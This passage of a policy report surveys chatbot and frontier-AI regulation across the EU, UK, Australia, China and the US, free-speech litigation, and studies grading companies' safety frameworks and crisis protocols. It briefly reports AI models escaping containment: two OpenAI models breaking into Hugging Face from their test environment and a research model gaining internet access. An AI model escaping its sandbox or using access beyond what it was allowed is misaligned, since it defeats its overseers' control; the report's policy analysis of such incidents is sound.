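Risks to ordinary chatbot users fit better under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in the law's strictest tier, which starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU. In October 2025, OpenAI had reported 120.4 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Agence Europe's *With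 its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*.

OpenAI must now assess systemic risks, including harm to minors and to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and pay for a yearly independent audit. GDPRLocal's *ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Designated Under the DSA* notes that the assessment must consider how the service's design contributes to those risks. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties and its own commitments. The company must publish the risk assessment and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit, but may remove confidential information. If OpenAI's first audit comes a year after its duties begin, the public will probably not see either document before early 2028.

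It is unclear how well rules for search engines suit a chatbot. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* points out that ChatGPT generates answers instead of just ranking web pages. OpenAI could argue that a teenager's long conversation about suicide, in which ChatGPT never searches the web, has little to do with its search function. The Commission could reply that it designated ChatGPT as a service and that users see a single product.

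Other chatbots can come under the act through the platform that hosts them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X over its Grok tool in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform. A stand-alone companion app with a few million European users would avoid the risk-assessment and audit duties.

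### The United Kingdom, Australia and China

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the UK's Online Safety Act applies to services where users share content with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things is not covered. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

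User-to-user and search services must write an assessment of the risk from illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, another of the risks to children. They keep these records and show them to Ofcom, the regulator, on request. Only the largest services, in categories that Ofcom assigns, must send it the full record and publish a summary.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner relies more on direct questions. The commissioner can send a company a legal notice requiring it to explain how it meets the government's safety expectations. In October 2025 the commissioner sent notices to four companion chatbot companies, including the maker of Chai, whose published crisis protocol is two paragraphs long. A company that fails to answer risks fines of up to A$825,000 a day. The commissioner can publish summaries of the answers, which may reveal information that a company would not have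 volunteered. Separately, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbot providers to keep sexual material and content about self-harm away from children.

China has the most demanding filing system and discloses the least to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A technical standard for these assessments requires a model to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions, refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer.

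China's process resembles a safety promise with a pass mark and a consequence, except that the state sets the mark. Officials publish the names of services that have completed the process, but outsiders never see the scores. A strict test can also serve the wrong goal, because the questions a Chinese model should refuse include political ones.

The same regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft would require a provider to assess its service at launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and to send the report to provincial officials. The assessment would cover how the service identifies users at high risk and how a human takes over the conversation.

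| Regime | Who can see the full document | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Bill C-34 (not yet law) | Digital Safety Commission | The plan, without confidential business information or the data inventory |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| EU Digital Services Act | European Commission | Risk assessments and audit reports, with redactions |
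| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom, on request or by filing | Summaries from the largest services |
| Australian notices | eSafety Commissioner | Whatever the commissioner publishes |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Names of services that have completed filing |

### What regulators and the public can each do

The hypothetical Company A's detector caught 18% of the conversations with a real risk of suicide. In Canada, the company might give that figure in its full plan but disclose in the posted version only that a detector scans every message. The Commission could demand the records behind the 18%, compare that figure with other companies' results and order improvements. A parent who read the posted version would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

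Suppose instead that the company reports, in good faith, that its chatbot always connects suicidal users to an open crisis line, but one of the lines it uses has stopped taking calls at night. Users would discover this within days, while officials might not find out until the next plan. Anyone, including the company's staff, can compare a published claim with the product, but most staff will never see a confidential filing. Bill C-34 would let an employee report such a problem to the Commission and ask it to keep their identity secret.

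Regulators also depend on companies to report incidents promptly. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, but the episode shows that officials can learn of an incident from a public post before they receive a filing.

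The best reason for confidentiality is that some details are dangerous to publish. A Model Report may describe a way around a model's safeguards on biological weapons, which the AI Office needs to know about but an attacker could use. This reason is much weaker for crisis protocols. Knowing that a chatbot misses 82% of suicidal users wouldn't help anyone attack it, although the figure would embarrass the company and help people suing it.

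Confidential filing can make a lawsuit harder. Under Bill C-34, information that a company designates as confidential is generally inadmissible in court unless the Commission discloses it or requires its disclosure. Read literally, this rule could stop a bereaved family from using the 18% figure as evidence, though a judge might apply it only to the Commission's copy. The Commission may release the figure if it is relevant to a matter before the Commission and disclosure is in the public interest, so the family's case could depend on whether officials are willing to release it despite the company's designation.

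## Legal objections to compulsory publication

Canada's Bill C-34 would let a company withhold much of its safety plan from the public. In the United States, a company can also ask a court to strike down the duty to publish, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech.

### The free speech argument

The argument against a publication law has four steps:

1. A written policy is speech, and the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as people's.
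2. Forcing someone to speak is as serious as forcing them to stay silent.
3. A law that dictates what someone must write about regulates the content of speech, and courts presume that such laws are unconstitutional.
4. Courts are more lenient if the speech is commercial, but a safety policy is not commercial speech.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepts the first three steps, so most disputes there are about the fourth. Commercial speech usually means speech that only proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. In close cases, courts also consider whether the speech refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a court might apply, two of which are named after Supreme Court cases.

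| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The speech is not commercial | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* | The speech is commercial | A substantial interest, and a law that directly advances it and goes no further than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* | The speech is commercial, purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without undue burden | The law survives |

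Until recently, courts usually applied *Zauderer* when a law made a business disclose facts. But in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is controversial. Courts have since struck down mandatory cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk. A developer could make the same argument about frontier AI frameworks, since experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

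Some critics want to confine *Zauderer* to misleading advertising. A commentary from AEI points out that the original case concerned lawyers' advertisements that could deceive clients about fees. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this narrow reading a minority position, but if courts adopted it, most disclosure laws would lose their easiest defense.

### X Corp. v. Bonta

California's AB 587, enacted in 2022, required social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to post their terms of service and file a report with the attorney general twice a year. A company had to report whether its terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and, after an amendment, the distribution of controlled substances. It also had to provide any definitions, describe its policies on these categories, and report how many posts it had flagged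 and acted on. Omitting or misrepresenting required information could cost a company up to $15,000 per violation per day.

X Corp., which owns the platform X, sued in September 2023. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision a year later in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). California argued that the law was only a transparency measure, to which Judge Smith replied, "transparency into what?" The court held that a company's definition of hate speech or disinformation expresses a view on a heated political question, even if the company has already written it down. It also held that the reports were not advertisements and that companies had no economic motive to write them.

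The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the law could meet that standard. The judges thought that a narrower law could have informed consumers. For example, the state could have asked companies whether they moderated a category of content without requiring them to define it, though the court did not say that such a law would be constitutional.

The ruling covered the definitions, the policies on the listed categories and the statistics. On appeal, X Corp. had not challenged the duty to post terms of service. The court left open whether the state could require the rest of the report, such as an explanation of how a company responds to users' complaints.

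California then settled and conceded that part of the law violated the First Amendment, according to Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025). California Insider's *California and X Corp. Reach Settlement in First Amendment Dispute* reported that the state agreed to pay nearly $350,000 of X Corp.'s legal fees. Frankfurt Kurnit's *X'ed Out* (2025) explains that the final judgment of March 2025 permanently blocked the disputed provisions, but that companies must still file the rest of the report.

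### How a crisis protocol compares

Like AB 587, California's rules on crisis protocols require companies to write about a subject the state chooses. The yearly count of crisis referrals is also similar to AB 587's count of flagged posts. California could not defend the rules just by saying that companies write their own protocols, because the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar defense of AB 587.

The main difference is the subject, since a company that writes "if a user mentions suicide, our chatbot shows the number of a crisis line" states a fact about its product. It does not have to take a side in a political dispute, and a parent could use the information to choose a chatbot. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts may be more comfortable with disclosures that explain how a product works than with ones that imply it is harmful or adopt the government's judgments. By that standard, a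 crisis protocol should be one of the easier documents to defend.

The child safety policy that California will require from July 2027 is more open to legal challenge. The Ninth Circuit blocked a different California law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children and how they reduced those risks. The court reasoned that the law required businesses "to opine on" the risk of children seeing harmful content. A chatbot provider that must explain how its design prevents severe psychological harm to children could raise the same objection.

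If a court struck down only the duty to publish a crisis protocol, the provider would still have to maintain one. A provider might also challenge the duty to maintain the protocol, arguing that limits on a chatbot's replies restrict the company's speech. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the state's new child safety law, rejects this argument where the AI is operating on its own and no person chose the message. In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, a judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defense and let the case proceed, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule.

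Careful wording can make a law easier to defend. In testimony on a Maryland chatbot bill, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) warned against regulating every reply that "relates to" self-harm, because that would include replies that discourage it. EPIC suggested targeting replies that encourage self-harm, which no company is likely to defend as its own opinion. It also called the phrase "meeting a user's social needs" too vague, and California's definition of a companion chatbot uses almost the same words. EPIC's proposed text still required companies to publish their crisis protocols and added a duty to test them every six months.

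### xAI's suit over training data

The main court challenge to an AI disclosure law concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train a generative AI system. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources and types of data and whether they include personal information. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. It argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

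On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. He applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the lenient *Zauderer* test because the case had little to do with misleading advertising. He warned that xAI might still win once the court had more evidence.

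xAI appealed. It says that California's only stated interest in the lower court was "consumer curiosity," which is not enough to justify the law, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replies that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases and limitations may come from. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state and argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

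The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law remains in force, and the district court has paused its proceedings. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, but the judges may have to decide which test applies.

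Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Supporters of the law xAI is challenging thought this unlikely. A ruling would bind federal courts in California, Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Hawaii, which all have crisis-protocol laws. Courts in New York and Illinois could reach a different conclusion.

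### Trade secrets, security and redaction

xAI argues that even a partial list of data sources could show rivals which data to collect. California answers that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Judge Bernal also found the company's evidence too general, citing its "generalizations and hypotheticals," according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

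OpenAI's summary, as Popular AI describes it, names broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. This information seems unlikely to help a rival. It also seems unlikely to help a consumer choose a chatbot, which weakens California's argument that the public needs the summaries.

SB 53 allows a developer to redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow. For example, a company could write that it had removed two paragraphs on a test of biological knowledge because they would help someone build a weapon. Readers would learn that the test exists but could not judge whether the redaction was necessary. The attorney general could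 still seek the full text in an investigation, since the developer must retain it.

A crisis protocol can also contain sensitive details, such as the exact phrases that trigger a detector. Publishing those phrases could help a teenager avoid them, which might justify withholding the phrases but not the detector's miss rate.

Filing confidentially with a regulator solves much of the trade secret problem. It also answers an objection to SB 1119 from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which said that publishing internal risk analyses could make staff less candid and invite lawsuits. The signed law does not require providers to publish their assessments.

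Some companies object even to confidential filing. The trade group TechNet complained that the bill's audits would give outsiders and the state proprietary information "even if nominally kept confidential." This worry has some basis, since officials can leak documents or lose them to hackers. But if that risk were enough to rule out confidential filing, regulators could hardly inspect any company.

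Keeping reports confidential only partly answers the free speech objection, because a company that must write a report for officials is still compelled to speak. But confidentiality could help the state show that a law is narrowly tailored, since the court in *X Corp.* objected partly to making companies define their categories "in a public report."

### The federal effort to displace state laws

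A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. No federal statute displaces the state AI laws as of early December 2026, but the Trump administration has tried several other approaches, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces:

- In December 2025, an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
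- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement claiming that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, such as Colorado's law on high-risk AI systems.

EPIC says neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel state laws. The executive order does not repeal any of them, and the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. But a state may change its law to avoid a long legal fight. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

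Congress has the power to override state laws, but its members disagree about how far to go. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the draft would have required leading developers to undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

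Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act (HR 9925) is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and its copies in New York and Illinois. The bill would preserve rules for companies that deploy AI and protections for minors, so most chatbot laws would probably survive. A company that both trains a model and runs a chatbot might still argue that a state's crisis-protocol law regulates it as a developer.

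In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption," under which a state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal one. That test could be hard to apply. If the federal law required a yearly audit and incident reports within five days, Illinois's law would survive, because it requires an audit and sets a 72-hour deadline for most reports. New York's law sets the same deadline but requires no audit, so its survival would depend on whether a court compared the laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

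The usual argument for preemption is that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state. This is a fairly weak argument for overriding the frontier AI laws, because the three states' requirements are so similar. It is stronger for chatbot laws, which vary more, but the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave those in place. A federal law could still improve on the state laws by extending audits nationwide. Opponents worry that Congress would replace state protections with weaker ones.

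Democrats will control the House from January 2027. If the sponsors reintroduce the bill then, President Trump could veto a version that preserved the stricter state laws.

### The burden on small companies

Writing a short crisis protocol costs little, but assessments and audits can be expensive. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told California legislators that SB 1119's annual assessments and audits would impose disproportionate costs on its members. A hypothetical $200,000 audit would cost 20% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $1 million, but 0.04% for one that brings in $500 million.

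TechNet also objected to the pace of legislation. California was adding duties before companies had filed any reports under SB 243, so legislators had little evidence of whether the first law worked. TechNet warned that providers might need two overlapping protocols for the same crisis. The signed version of SB 1119 deals with part of the overlap by replacing SB 243's separate rules for minors.

Legislators can exempt smaller companies. SB 53 requires frameworks only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and AB 587 set its threshold at $100 million. AB 2013 and SB 243 have no size threshold.

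Revenue indicates what a company can afford, but it is a poor measure of how many people its chatbot could harm. A free companion app might have millions of teenage users and almost no income. A threshold based on the number of users, which Canada's cabinet would set under Bill C-34, would cover that app, though its maker might struggle to pay for an audit. One solution is to require a crisis protocol from every provider and audits only from those with many users.

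A narrower definition of a chatbot can also reduce the burden. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, objects to bills that treat a store's customer service bot like an artificial companion, since few people become emotionally dependent on such a bot. ITIF opposes many other chatbot rules, including time limits and mandatory age checks for all users, but supports requiring protocols that refer suicidal users to crisis services.

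## What studies of the published documents have found

Researchers have graded most of the frontier AI frameworks that companies published voluntarily. Few of these frameworks state clearly what would make the company stop, or who could make it stop. Chatbot crisis protocols are shorter and contain even less that a reader can check. Since California's laws took effect in January 2026, several leading developers have described their risks more fully, and some have loosened their promises to pause.

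### Scores for frontier AI frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published under the Seoul pledge. The study comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit specializing in AI risk management. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. Frameworks score higher for firm commitments such as "we will" than for tentative wording such as "we may consider."

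Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, Meta and Google DeepMind scored between 20% and 24%, and the other seven scored 18% or less, with Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores are low partly because the standard is so high. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and the researchers call their own benchmark aspirational. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already done. A framework that matched the best existing one on every criterion would score 54%, so a typical company could triple its score by copying others. The gap is widest on governance, where such a framework would score 75% and the median is 20%. If publication leads companies to copy each other's good ideas, the effect was still small at the end of 2025.

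The commonest gaps concern the decisions that matter most:

- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how anyone would measure severity.
- No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed. Most frameworks cover two to four familiar dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and few explain why they leave out others.
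- For the risk of losing control of a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits, and most scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk. Only Anthropic described such a job in detail.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools for the companies than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third. They graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

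The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, on nine companies across 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

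Grades for frameworks alone ran from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The reviewers complained that thresholds are rarely numerical, that independent audits are missing and that it is often unclear who can block a release. OpenAI's leaders, for instance, can override its Safety Advisory Group. The grades are weaker evidence than an independent confirmation of the SaferAI study would be, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators, drew on its evidence and contributed only the grading for this part of the index.

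Some of the grades also depend on more than the documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework but got a D- for frameworks, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. Mistral, which also has no published framework, got an F. But Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which a company gives its framework to the AI Office, so officials may have a document that the reviewers never saw.

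Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 short of a C+. A few indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities, such as those that give companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

### Scores for pledges and for transparency

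Researchers checked other promises before they checked frameworks. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as testing models and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%.

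The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that doesn't match the company scores it reports.) A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose details of its security. For most of the commitments, the companies had never promised to publish proof.

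High scores can also mislead. The companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them passed automatically because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned its point for protecting children by partnering with two child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave the point for any constructive step, because the White House text committed companies only to "protecting children" without defining it. A company could therefore pass without anyone checking how its chatbot treats children.

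In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used 100 indicators to score 13 companies on how much they reveal about their main models, from the training data to the effects on society. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are hard to compare because the researchers had since rewritten many of the indicators and added companies that disclose little. They also wrote the reports for six companies, including Anthropic, that had not submitted their own, and companies that write their own tend to score higher. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

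Developers disclosed the least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They published many safety tests, but rarely with enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. Companies that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more open than those that serve consumers, so the disclosures are less useful for learning about chatbots. The scores are also becoming outdated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models behind them, including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, all of which newer models have replaced.

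### How much weight the scores can bear

| Study | Companies | Criteria | Scores | How the graders worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | 65, weighted | 8% to 34%, median 18% | One researcher scored governance and another the rest; two more reviewed all scores |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 30, yes or no | 13% to 83%, average 53% | Two researchers scored separately, then the whole team settled disagreements |
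| Wan and colleagues | 13 | 100 | 14 to 95, average 41 | The team scored the reports and discussed disclosures with companies |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | 37, no fixed weights | F to C+ | Seven experts graded in their own fields; individual grades are confidential |

Wang and colleagues give the clearest measure of whether two graders would reach the same answer. Their two raters agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 76%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people answering yes-or-no questions will often agree by luck. If each rater said yes 53% of the time, which is the share in the final scores, they would agree by chance on about half the questions:

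0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50

The raters therefore got about half of the way from chance to perfect agreement:

(0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.5

The team says that vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement. This vagueness also makes the commitments hard to enforce and close rankings unreliable. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so Anthropic's 80% and Google's 77% differ by one answer.

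In the SaferAI study, the reviewers discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. That probably made the scores more consistent, but the final scores don't show how much independent readers would have disagreed. The researchers published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so anyone can check them.

Rankings also depend on what a study counts. Meta scored one point above Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, which covers only the text of frameworks. Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modeling threats and monitoring models after release. The Future of Life Institute ranked Google DeepMind clearly higher overall because it also considered research, testing and governance.

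None of these methods can show whether a company follows its policy. Stelling and colleagues say their scores may be too high for a company that ignores its well-written policy and too low for one with good practices but a thin document. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing in its framework to share test results. Their criteria also give credit for making a commitment, whatever its quality, so a company can score well for setting a danger threshold so high that no model reaches it until too late. The Future of Life Institute likewise has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

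Scores are much more useful for identifying omissions. If a framework contains no pass mark, any reader can confirm that it is missing, and good practice inside the company doesn't change what the document omits. A legislator setting minimum content requirements could start with the subjects on which nearly every company scored close to zero.

### A reading of four crisis protocols

Researchers have paid less attention to crisis protocols, which are newer. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and other groups, reviewed AI labs' public policies on suicide and self-harm. It found that chatbots detect and respond to risk in different and "often opaque" ways. It wants the industry to agree on common guidance.

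The protocols from Anthropic, Inflection AI and CHAI fit that description. The table compares them on six points and also includes the detection method from flrt ai's *Safety & Crisis Support*, a page for another companion app. The comparison covers only a few documents, chosen because they were easy to find, and other providers may do better or worse.

| | Anthropic (Claude) | Inflection AI (Pi) | CHAI | flrt ai |
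|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection method | "Automated systems"; a linked post says more | Not described | Scans every user message | Keyword check and a language model |
| Test procedure | None; says it evaluates its systems regularly | None; mentions custom benchmarks | None | Not assessed |
| Pass mark | None | None | None | Not assessed |
| Results | None; some in the linked post | None | None | Not assessed |
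| Outside review | None; consults outside partners | None | None | Not assessed |
| Date | None | December 22, 2025 | None | Not assessed |

The small app, flrt ai, gives the fullest account of detection. By its account, a scanner checks every message for known crisis phrases, and a language model also judges context, tone and intent to catch distress expressed in other words. Anyone can test this by paraphrasing a suicidal thought and seeing whether the hotline card appears. For Claude, readers have to follow the link to Anthropic's post on user wellbeing to learn that a small AI model scans active conversations. The protocol limits this detection to Anthropic's own consumer app, so users of other companies' products built on Claude can't count on it.

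CHAI's safety page is specific about age checks. It names the firm that carries them out, Persona, and explains that users can take a selfie or show an identity document. Its description of how CHAI scans for self-harm is two sentences long and has no comparable detail.

The missing dates matter because a company could quietly rewrite its protocol after a death, and a parent or journalist couldn't tell without an archived copy. When a framework changes, by contrast, researchers can compare the versions, as Zhu did.

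California's law, *CA SB243*, does little to fill these gaps. It requires a provider to publish "details on the protocol," which a provider can reasonably read as excluding test scores. The scores won't appear in the annual reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention either, because those reports "shall include only" the referral count and the protocols. A company that wanted to give the state its miss rate would have to do so separately. Companies may also have legal reasons to leave out numbers. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington let private individuals sue under these laws.

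Some providers describe their safety practices in documents that aren't labeled as protocols. OpenAI has written that ChatGPT directs suicidal users in the United States to the 988 hotline and that it automatically blocks replies that go against the model's safety training. In a later post, OpenAI described "safety summaries," short notes that let ChatGPT take account of worrying things a user said earlier. The company developed these with psychiatrists and psychologists. The company behind Replika, a companion app, uses a help page to tell users in crisis to exit the app and call emergency services. These pages don't show whether either company has also posted a formal protocol.

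October Health's *Risk of Harm Detection* (2026) describes the method and results of a test of Luna, the company's mental health chatbot, on 100 scripted messages in five groups by severity. Most replies needed at least 6 out of 8 points to pass, but replies to messages that only hinted at a risk needed 5. Replies also had to meet a separate requirement to do no harm. Luna passed 99 of the 100 cases in September 2026.

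The detail lets readers see the result's weaknesses. In 29 cases, a moderation system responded with a standard emergency message, which received a fixed passing score. Of Luna's 71 judged replies, 70 passed, so the true failure rate on similar messages could be as high as 7.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. The test's designers also scripted the messages, and a score on single messages may be a poor guide to performance in long conversations, where Anthropic's models did much worse. Inflection AI has published no result for Pi, so readers can't examine it in the same way.

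### What changed in frameworks and system cards

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. By June 2026, five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had one, and all five were already on METR's list. None of the nine therefore published a framework for the first time in the law's first five months, but the content of the published frameworks changed.

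| Developer | Added or expanded | Dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside review of its risk reports | Promise to pause even if competitors do not |
| OpenAI | Safety cases and reviews before staff use and before release | Requirements that it can now adjust to competitors' behavior |
| Google DeepMind | Coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use | Earlier pause commitments |
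| Meta | More detail on identifying risks and modeling threats; loss of control | Earlier pause commitments |
| xAI | A fuller framework | Specific capability thresholds from its draft |

Most of these entries come from the institute's reviewers. Not all of the changes happened after January. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI removed its thresholds in August 2025, after Grok 4 had exceeded those for cyberattacks.

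Anthropic's change drew the most criticism. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not make a model safe enough, whatever its competitors did. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic says only that it will consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. The company argued that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

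This argument has some merit. If a rival is three months behind, a company that pauses for a year keeps a dangerous capability out of the world for only three months. But the same argument could have been made in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and the promise was valuable partly because it did not depend on anyone else. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board." Others saw the same condition at several companies and warned of a race to the bottom, since each company can point to the others as its reason not to stop. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

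Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said that they would support slowing down or pausing under some conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals depend on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. They don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Without those definitions, it is hard to imagine what would count as Anthropic breaking its new promise, whereas an outsider could have caught it breaking the old one.

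Despite this, Anthropic's framework got the highest grade of the nine. The reviewers found it the most detailed, with clear definitions, risk tiers and a senior official in charge. A company can rank first even as it weakens its main promise, so anyone using these grades should also compare the framework with its previous version.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35-second figure is one of the few that a tester with access could check.

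OpenAI wrote this after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company voluntarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, from September 20 to October 1, even though its framework is loosely worded. The text of a framework is therefore a limited guide to what a developer will do.

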